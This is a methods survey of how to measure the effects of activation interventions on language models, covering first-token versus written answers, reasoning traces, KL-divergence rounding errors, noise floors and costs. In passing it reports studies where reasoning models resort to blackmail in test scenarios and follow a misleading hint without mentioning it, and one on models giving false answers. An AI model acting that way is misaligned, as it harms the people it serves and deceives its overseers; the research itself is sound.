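Suppose a researcher asks a question with four lettered options and measures each letter's probability as the first token of the reply. The model starts 92% of its replies with a phrase such as "The correct answer is", 6% with "C" and 2% with "A". Among the letters, C leads A by 1.1 nats. But if 80% of the replies that start with a phrase choose A, the model answers A about 76% of the time. An intervention that triples the probability of "A" as the first token, at the expense of the phrases, removes C's lead but adds less than one percentage point to the share of A answers.

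Two papers from 2024 measured how often the first token and the written answer disagree. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models 414 questions from public opinion surveys, each with the options in ten different orders. They compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer in the full greedy reply, which a trained classifier extracted with 99% accuracy. The mismatch rate was 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion one. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they found:

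| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Refusals explain part of the mismatch on the opinion questions, because one of the letters always has the highest probability, even when the model is about to decline to answer. The prompt also affected the first-token probabilities and the written answers differently. When it included a sample question answered with "C", Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly. An intervention could likewise raise a letter's probability at the first token without having the same effect on the written answer.

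The companion paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that Gemma 7B's first-token answer differed from its written answer 56.8% of the time. In the three models with high mismatch rates, shuffling the options changed the written answers less than the first-token answers. In Mistral 7B, where the two usually agreed, shuffling affected both equally.

Some later models are even less likely to start with a letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) checked how often the most probable first token on MMLU was an option letter, then repeated the test with a fixed start to the reply, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:".

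| Model | Letter comes first | Letter comes first after the fixed start |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

The fixed start almost solves the problem for Llama and Qwen, but Phi-4 would still begin with something else more than half the time.

A fixed start may also fail to make the choice stable. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models, including Qwen 3, predict people's answers to political surveys. They presented each question in four formats, with the options lettered or written out and in normal or reversed order. They then measured agreement across formats on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.32 after a fixed start, and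 0.76 when the model wrote a free reply and then classified it.

### Text the model would not write

When researchers fix the start of an answer, they measure what the model would answer if it had begun that way, rather than what it would answer on its own. The same is true of any text they feed in by teacher forcing. The model may continue a text well even if it would never have produced that text itself.

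*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compared models by the probability they gave to human-written replies and by how closely their greedy replies matched those texts. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B had the largest gap in probability of any pair of small models tested, yet they were the only pair with no detectable difference in how closely their greedy replies matched the human ones. One possible reason is that each model continues a human's words in the first test and its own words in the second. Another is that there was only one human reply per question, so a good answer in different words scored poorly. The study didn't test these explanations.

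Candidate scores can also favour an answer the model would almost never write. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as who runs a company, where models often prefer a former office-holder to the current one. Steering along a single direction made the current name score higher in 29% to 62% of the cases studied, depending on the model. Random vectors of the same length did so in 18% to 31%.

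The current name counted as known to the model only if its mean log-probability was at least −3 per token when the question included a date. That is a probability of about 5% per token, so a three-token name could qualify with a total probability of about 1 in 8,000. A flip between the two names shows a change in preference, but either name may still be a rare reply.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, directly tested whether the source of a text matters. They gave reasoning models scenarios in which some models resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, then inserted into the written reasoning a sentence that might discourage this, such as an expression of doubt. Some of these sentences were off-policy, meaning the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. The researchers wrote these by hand, or took them from another model or from the same model's reasoning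 in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they let the model continue from that point many times and picked a continuation with the intended meaning.

On-policy sentences affected the final decision much more than off-policy sentences, whose effects were near zero. Some kinds of on-policy sentence eliminated the behaviour entirely. In the blackmail scenario, 25% to 28% of the off-policy sentences had no visible effect on the text right after them, compared with 11% of the on-policy ones. Models often ignored the off-policy sentences or quickly overrode them.

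These were changes to the text, not to activations, so they are only indirect evidence about candidate scoring. But they suggest that scoring sentences that the model didn't write, such as the GPT-4 continuations that Pres and colleagues used, could give a wrong estimate of an intervention's effect on the model's own text. Researchers can reduce this risk by taking candidates from the model's own replies in both the baseline and the intervened run. Baseline replies alone would leave out any that only the intervention makes likely.

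### Shifts that later steps undo or amplify

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) changed which answer Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention while solving puzzles. Each puzzle had several candidate answers, and the model named various candidates in its written reasoning. Just before the model named one candidate, they replaced its activations at layer 20 with those from just before it named another.

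The intervention switched the next candidate the model mentioned to the other one in 70.0% of 397 items. Activations from a random position in the same text did this in 8.6% of items, and noise of equal size did it in 0.3%. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of items (about two), compared with 0.3% (about one) without any intervention. A readout at the altered position would have shown a large effect, even though that effect almost never carried through to the answer. The model probably recovered because it still had access to the puzzle and the rest of its reasoning.

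Han and colleagues call this result exploratory. They designed the test after another intervention had failed its check, and they had not decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect. They also point out that the swap was likely to work on the next mention, because the activations just before a name must contain the information the later layers use to write it.

Small shifts can also add up. In another experiment in *Thought Branches*, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favours option B. Macar and colleagues selected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the first few sentences of each under the same question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with more and more sentences. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually,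 without a jump at any one sentence. A probability readout at a single point in such a text would capture only a small part of the total effect. (A small shift can also change the text at once if the top two tokens are nearly tied.)

### From multiple choice to free text

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested whether steering effects on multiple-choice questions carry over to free replies, using contrastive activation addition on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice questions, the study measured the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, rescaled so that the two options sum to 1. Steering moved this probability in the intended direction by an average of 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new questions. Random directions with the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts had almost no effect.

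For the free replies, Raj wrote 24 prompts for each of three behaviours and limited the steering strength to keep the expected loss on three multiple-choice tests within 3 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated the replies from 0 to 4 without knowing which ones came from a steered run:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
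| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

The shift in probabilities predicted the change in rating in both directions only for sycophancy. Steering away from refusal reduced it, but steering towards it did not increase it. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised its rating by about the same amount, which looks more like a general disturbance than control over the behaviour. Raj did not check the ratings against human judgments, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

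Part of the problem may be computing vectors from multiple-choice answers. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) note that the 2024 paper that introduced contrastive activation addition had already reported limited transfer to free text. They computed new vectors from complete replies and asked which multiple-choice findings still held.

Their method for choosing a layer did carry over to free text. For each layer, they measured how well the vector separates the two groups of training activations, as the distance between the group averages divided by the spread within the groups. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the best separation gave a median of 97% of the gain from searching all 22 layers. On free text, the figure was 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens they used to compute the vector.

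On multiple-choice questions with good separation, the position of an input's activation along the steering direction predicted whether steering would work on that input. This prediction was unreliable for free text across behaviours and models. A multiple-choice test can therefore help to decide where to steer, but it doesn't reliably predict how steering will change a particular reply.

### Models that reason before they answer

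A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the letter probabilities at the first token do not measure the probability of the answer it eventually writes. A researcher can read the probabilities at the end instead, but they depend on the reasoning that came before. If $r$ is a reasoning text, the probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over all the texts the model might write:

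$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 after 30% of its reasoning texts and 0.01 after the rest, so the overall probability of "yes" is 0.304. If a researcher samples one text for the baseline run and another for the intervened run, and the intervention has no effect, the two answers will still differ 42% of the time.

Feeding both runs the same text removes this noise but can also remove the effect. An intervention might raise the share of texts leading to "yes" from 30% to 50% without changing the final probability of "yes" after either kind of text. The overall probability of "yes" would rise to 0.50, but both runs would give it the same probability on any fixed text.

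With $P$ for the baseline run, $P'$ for the intervened run and $x$ left out, the total change splits exactly into two parts:

$$P'(a)-P(a) = \sum_r \big[P'(r)-P(r)\big]P(a \mid r) + \sum_r P'(r)\big[P'(a \mid r)-P(a \mid r)\big].$$

The first sum is the effect of writing different reasoning, and the second is the effect on the answer once the reasoning is written. Teacher forcing on texts from the intervened run measures only the second sum. To measure the whole effect, the researcher has to sample reasoning from both runs. Reading the answer's probability after each text, instead of sampling the answer, hardly reduces the noise, lowering the variance by about 5% in the example. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) separately reports scores taken directly and scores taken after reasoning.

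Forced answers show how the model's preference develops during its reasoning. The researcher cuts the reasoning off partway, adds words that make the model answer immediately, and reads the probabilities of the candidate answers. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this at 98,310 points in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it chose moves in a small maze. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. At the last cut, the forced move matched the actual one in all 1,276 decisions.

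The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues found almost the same pattern when they used only cuts before the reasoning first mentioned a move as a decision, so the model was not just repeating a choice it had already written down. A shift measured at one early cut may therefore disappear by the end. Comparing the baseline and intervened runs at several cuts can show whether it lasts.

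They also used forced answers to compare changes to the text with changes to the activations. Adding a sentence that called the second most likely move correct made the model prefer that move in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the eventual move had a probability of at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Adding a steering vector to the last 12 reasoning tokens produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, no more than a random vector did. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

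The strong effect of an added sentence seems to conflict with *Thought Branches*, where Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences did very little. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also measured the effect differently. Okcu and colleagues forced an answer immediately after the sentence, while Macar and colleagues let the model go on reasoning, which gave it a chance to reject the sentence. Forcing an answer also makes the model answer at a point where it would otherwise have kept reasoning. Letting the model finish many times from that same point takes more computing but measures the decision it actually reaches.

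### When the output is an action

Some models produce text and actions through separate parts that read the same activations. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a driving model's activations. This shifted its planned path by 0.142 metres on average, while the KL divergence on its written explanation was only about 0.0001 per token. A divergence over text tokens can't detect a change that reaches only the action, so researchers need to measure the planned action of such models separately.

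### What only sampled text tests

For a model that people use through text, generated replies are the only readout that covers the whole process, including where the model answers, the text it writes before that, the decoding rule and the point at which it stops. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that generated replies are what ultimately matters because users see the replies, not the scores. It found that models did considerably worse on some seemingly solved benchmarks when they had to write the answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a difference in the other direction, with models scoring much lower on multiple-choice tests when researchers compared the likelihoods of the options than when the models wrote a reply. Neither result is about interventions, but together they show that one kind of score can't simply substitute for the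 other.

Generated text can also reveal damage that may not show up in a choice between two options. Raj excluded 12 of 288 sets of replies because at least one reply in each had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven with steering away from refusal and five with steering towards hallucination. The steering strengths Raj had chosen to preserve multiple-choice accuracy lowered accuracy on written maths problems by 10 percentage points on average, although most of the individual drops were small enough to be due to chance.

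To test what users would see, a researcher has to sample more than once, with the settings users get. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* samples replies to show that a model can give a false answer even when it assigns the true one a higher probability. If the true answer has a probability of 0.7 and the false one 0.3, three users in ten would still get the false answer at temperature 1 without truncation.

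## How small an effect can be measured, and at what cost?

Reading probabilities directly removes sampling noise, but other sources of error remain. Computers round the numbers they store, and the same weights and text can give slightly different logits when the software arranges the computation differently. These errors matter mainly for small effects. An effect averaged over fifty prompts might also be larger or smaller on another fifty, and this variation matters for effects of any size.

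### Why rounding destroys small divergences

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 in the baseline run, and an intervention changes these to 0.5001 and 0.4999. The KL divergence is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.5001} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.4999} = -0.00009999 + 0.00010001 = 0.00000002 \text{ nats}.$$

The two terms almost completely cancel, leaving a divergence 5,000 times smaller than either term. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so the computer may store 0.5001 with an error of up to 0.00000003. This error is larger than the divergence, so the computed value can be much too large, zero or even negative.

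Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured how common this is in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Users had reported negative divergences since 2019 and were usually advised to replace them with zero. Doing this hides the negative values but leaves many positive values that are just as wrong.

PyTorch's results for simple one-variable distributions, such as the normal and the exponential, were compared with exact references. When the true divergence was near $10^{-7}$ nats, 86% of the 32-bit results were off by at least 1%. Below about $10^{-10}$ nats, roughly 30% were negative. In 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about three digits, the same failure appeared near $10^{-3}$ nats.

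Those percentages don't carry over directly to language models, so Yang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with compressed copies of itself. For the copy closest to the original, the true average was 0.00045 nats per token. PyTorch's standard function, working in 16 bits, underestimated this average by 19% and gave a negative value for 30% of the tokens. Converting the logits to 32 bits before computing the probabilities also removed the error in the average. For a copy 0.031 nats away, about the size of the effect in the running example, the 16-bit error was under half a percent.

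(One of the function's settings, "mean", causes a different error. It divides by the vocabulary size as well as the number of positions, so the result is about 150,000 times too small for this model, and in 16 bits it can round to zero.)

Patching studies often work with much smaller divergences. To find which connections between components matter, a researcher can ablate them one at a time and score each by the KL divergence between the normal output and the altered one. Yang and colleagues checked these scores in 32-bit arithmetic, counting a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%:

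| Task and model | Wrong scores | Median true score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 Small | 19% | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Completing a range of years, GPT-2 Small | 46% | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 Medium | 59% | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Nearly all the errors were in scores below about $10^{-6}$, and the 1,000 most important connections were the same with or without them. The errors therefore matter mostly to a researcher who uses a very low cutoff, or who wants to show that a connection has no effect.

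### A formula that starts from the logits

The repair that Yang and colleagues propose avoids the cancellation. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the logits in the baseline and intervened runs, $p$ and $q$ the corresponding distributions, and $r$ the most probable token in the intervened run. Then

$$d_v = (z_v - z'_v) - (z_r - z'_r), \qquad C = \log\Big(1 + \sum_v q(v)\,(e^{d_v}-1)\Big), \qquad w_v = d_v - C,$$

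$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v q(v)\,\big[w_v e^{w_v} - (e^{w_v} - 1)\big].$$

1. The first step subtracts the logits of the two runs before any softmax, while the small differences are still intact. Subtracting token $r$'s difference removes any amount that the intervention added to every logit, since this has no effect on the probabilities.
2. $C$ corrects for the fact that each run's probabilities must sum to one. Libraries have special functions for $e^x - 1$ and $\log(1+x)$ that stay accurate when $x$ is tiny.
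3. $w_v$ is then the log ratio $\log p(v)/q(v)$.
4. In the last line, $q(v)e^{w_v}$ equals $p(v)$, so the first part of the bracket sums to the ordinary KL divergence. The second part sums to zero, because both distributions sum to one. Subtracting it leaves the total unchanged but makes every token's term zero or positive.

For small changes, the bracket is about $w_v^2/2$. The code uses a series in that case, because computing the bracket directly would bring the cancellation back. In the two-token example, each token contributes about 0.00000001 nats, and the two contributions add up instead of cancelling.

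On one graphics processor, this formula took 72 milliseconds for 512 positions with a vocabulary of 151,936, and PyTorch's function took 3.2. A faster fix is to convert the logits to 64 bits and use the ordinary formula. Yang and colleagues found that extra precision often failed for their simple distributions, whose parameters could be almost identical. But when they compared different ways of running the same language model, the ordinary formula in 64 bits agreed with the reference to within one part in a million.

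No formula can recover digits that the model has rounded away. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so a logit of 20 can't change by 0.05. A researcher looking for small shifts should at least compute the final multiplication by the unembedding matrix in 32 bits.

Rounding inside the earlier layers also affects the measurement. When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Medium in 16 bits and computed the divergences accurately, the ranking of connections still correlated at only 0.39 with the ranking from the 32-bit model.

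### The same weights, computed in a different order

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A model adds up thousands of numbers at every layer, and the order depends on the length of the text, the number of texts processed together (the batch size) and the routine the software uses for attention.

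A common case is the difference between a full pass, which processes all positions of a text at once, and cached decoding, which processes one token at a time using the KV cache. Yang and colleagues ran the same Qwen model both ways on the same 2,048 positions. The last column converts their divergences into a typical change in log-probability, using the approximation that a small KL divergence is half the variance of the logit changes.

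| Number format | KL divergence, cached against full | Positions with a different top token | Typical change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | $8 \times 10^{-11}$ nats | 0% | 0.00001 nats |
| 16-bit | 0.000018 nats | 0.3% | 0.006 nats |
| bfloat16 | 0.0011 nats | 1.9% | 0.05 nats |

Changing the batch size from 8 to 1 produced almost the same divergences. Switching to a different attention routine in bfloat16, with no intervention, produced a divergence of 0.039 nats and changed the top token at 8% of positions. That divergence is larger than the 0.034 nats in the running example.

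*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026), a study of text compression, shows how far such differences can spread. It searched for a single input vector that makes a frozen model reproduce a given text, adjusting the vector until the most probable token under teacher forcing was correct at every position. Greedy decoding then reproduced only 68.5% of the text for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.5% for Pythia-1.4B, although it should have reproduced the text exactly, because each correct token leads to the next.

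The search had stopped as soon as the right token had any lead, which left many near-ties. Teacher forcing processed the whole text in one pass, while greedy decoding ran the model on a text that grew by one token each time, so the attention routine added its numbers in a different order. This reversed some near-ties, and one early wrong token could cause errors in the rest. When Tarasov and colleagues ran greedy decoding with passes of the same fixed length as in training, they recovered most of the lost tokens.

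Switching to 32 bits did not help, even though the table shows only tiny differences at 32 bits. The search had settled the near-ties in the original arithmetic, and more accurate arithmetic can reverse them as easily as a different order of operations can. For an intervention study, using the same routine, batch size and caching in both runs therefore matters more than making each run as precise as possible.

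### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the value a readout gives when there is no effect. To measure it, a researcher runs the baseline twice on the same prompts and computes the readout between the two runs. The second run should match the intervened run in everything except the intervention itself. For a steering vector, this means running the code that adds the vector, but with the strength set to zero.

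If the software is deterministic, two identical runs differ by exactly zero, which can make the measurement floor look lower than it is. A real intervention changes the activations and therefore how later layers round them, even when it has no meaningful effect. A second check that disturbs the rounding on purpose, for example by changing the batch size, gives a more realistic floor. In Yang and colleagues' tests, changing the batch size and changing the caching led to nearly the same divergence within each number format, which suggests that the floor for such disturbances depends mainly on the format.

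If the noise is unrelated to the intervention, the variances of the logit changes they cause add up, and so do their KL divergences when these are small. A measured KL divergence of 0.0030 nats with a noise floor of 0.0011 would then leave about 0.0019 for the intervention. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* sets budgets of 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats on neutral text, which are close to the bfloat16 floor, so an unintended difference between runs could use up much of the budget.

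Noise raises the margin between two tokens' log-probabilities on some prompts and lowers it on others, so it tends to average out. If each token's log-probability varies independently by 0.05 nats, the margin varies by about 0.07 nats on one prompt and 0.007 nats when averaged over 100 prompts. Huang and Liu treat shifts of up to 0.05 nats as unresolved. On a single prompt, that threshold would be about right for bfloat16 and very cautious for 32-bit arithmetic.

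### Intervals over prompts

Even an exact measurement on fifty prompts is only an estimate of the average effect on others like them. A bootstrap shows how uncertain it is:

1. Compute the effect on each prompt by subtracting its baseline margin from its intervened margin.
2. Draw fifty prompts at random from the fifty, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average their effects.
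4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

Subtracting first matters because margins often differ far more between prompts than an intervention changes them, as they did in Huang and Liu's experiment.

A bootstrap must also resample independent units, and tokens from one text are not independent. Tarasov and colleagues tested whether surprising tokens took more work to compress. For Llama-3.1-8B, their 71,778 tokens came from just 50 texts, so they resampled whole texts. The correlation was 0.59, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.63. Treating every token as independent would have given an interval of roughly 0.585 to 0.595, about eight times too narrow. Similarly, Huang and Liu's 72 doses come from eighteen wordings and are not independent tests, so a bootstrap should resample the wordings.

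A bootstrap on the KL divergence alone can't show that an effect exists. Every prompt's divergence is zero or more, so the interval for the average almost always lies above zero. Researchers should instead subtract the noise floor, or the divergence of a matched control, from each prompt's divergence and compute the interval for the average difference.

*PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) gives some idea of how many texts a stable result may need. Lin and Sun ranked twelve versions of Llama-3.1-8B, most of them compressed, by how much their average loss differed from the original's. The average correlation with the ranking from 512 texts was 0.80 for rankings from 8 texts, 0.83 for 32 and 0.93 for 128. These versions differ in their weights, so the numbers are only a rough guide for activation interventions. Token counts also varied widely, with 511 answer tokens in 512 texts from a multiple-choice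 test and 52,184 in 512 texts of maths problems.

### Time

Lin and Sun also timed teacher forcing against greedy decoding on 256 grade-school maths problems, with the same model and hardware. Scoring the reference solutions took 8.9 seconds, and writing new ones took 556.7, about 63 times as long. The model wrote about twice as many tokens as the reference solutions contained, so scoring was about 31 times as fast per token. The 63-fold ratio would be higher for complete replies, because 13% of the replies were still unfinished at the limit of 1,024 tokens.

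Generation takes longer because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next, which leaves much of the processor idle when the batch is small. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, estimate that generating a reply with a cache takes about as many operations as one full pass over the finished text. Lin and Sun used batches of four and expect faster software to leave the ratio unchanged. Larger batches would probably reduce it, because they use the idle capacity.

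Candidate scoring also takes more compute with each added candidate. Thirty candidates need thirty passes over the full prompt if each is appended to it. With caching, the model can process the prompt once and then only each candidate's tokens, as long as the baseline and intervened runs both use caching.

### Memory

A full-vocabulary divergence needs much more memory than a candidate score. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so its logits at one position take up about 0.6 MB in 32-bit format. For 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each, the logits of both runs would take up about 608 GB.

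The researcher can usually store the final normalized vectors instead of the logits and recompute the logits later. In Qwen3-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, which take about 16 KB per position, or 16 GB for both runs.

Even temporary logits can exceed a processor's memory. For 32 texts of 4,096 tokens, one run's logits take 80 GB. Zhao and colleagues needed exact KL divergences for training a small model to imitate a larger one, so they wrote a program that works through the vocabulary in tiles. The method relies on rewriting the divergence as

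$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{\sum_v e^{z_v}(z_v - z'_v)}{Z} - \log Z + \log Z', \qquad Z = \sum_v e^{z_v}, \quad Z' = \sum_v e^{z'_v}.$$

For each tile of a few thousand tokens, a program can compute both runs' logits, add their contributions to the three sums, and discard the logits. It also tracks the largest logit so far and rescales the sums when a larger one appears, so that the exponentials don't overflow. This gives the exact divergence over all tokens while storing only a few running numbers per position. However, this version subtracts nearly equal quantities when the two runs are similar, so small effects require 64-bit sums or a second pass with the stable formula.

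Tiling reduces memory use but not the amount of arithmetic. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in Zhao and colleagues' study, multiplying by the unembedding matrix accounts for about 29% of the operations per token. The share is smaller in larger models.

### Access

Changing activations during a run normally requires the model's weights, and a researcher who has the weights can compute any of the readouts. Access to the readouts is a bigger obstacle for interventions on the input, such as removing a document from the prompt, because researchers can also make these through a company's interface, without the weights.

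| Readout | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Generated text and flip rate | Replies from both runs |
| Margin between two single tokens | Both tokens' log-probabilities at one position |
| Candidate scoring | Log-probabilities for a text the researcher supplies |
| KL divergence estimated from samples | Each sampled token's log-probability in both runs |
| Exact full-vocabulary divergence | All logits, or the final vectors and the unembedding matrix |

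Before designing a study around a commercial interface, a researcher should check the current documentation to see whether the interface returns log-probabilities, how many tokens it returns them for, and whether it can score supplied text or only its own replies. The researcher should also check whether the values are computed before or after temperature and truncation are applied. If the interface lists only the most probable tokens, a rare answer may be missing, and merging the unlisted tokens into one category gives only a lower bound on the KL divergence. The two runs being compared may also list different tokens, so only tokens on both lists can be kept separate.

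Where the interface can score supplied text, the researcher can estimate the divergence by averaging the log ratio $\log p/q$ over tokens sampled from the baseline at temperature 1 without truncation. Zhao and colleagues describe an alternative, due to Schulman, that averages

$$\rho - 1 - \log\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

The average of $\rho$ over baseline samples is 1, so the extra terms cancel on average and the estimate has the same mean. But no single token can make a negative contribution. For the running example, these are the numbers of sampled first tokens needed to bring the standard error down to 10% of the divergence:

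| Size of the intervention | KL divergence | Log ratio | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.034 nats | 3,500 | 4,300 |
| One tenth of the logit changes | 0.00022 nats | 880,000 | 4,600 |

The alternative is slightly worse for the full-size intervention, because "yes" is rare and its probability quadruples, so a few samples dominate the average. For the smaller intervention, it needs about 1/190 as many samples.
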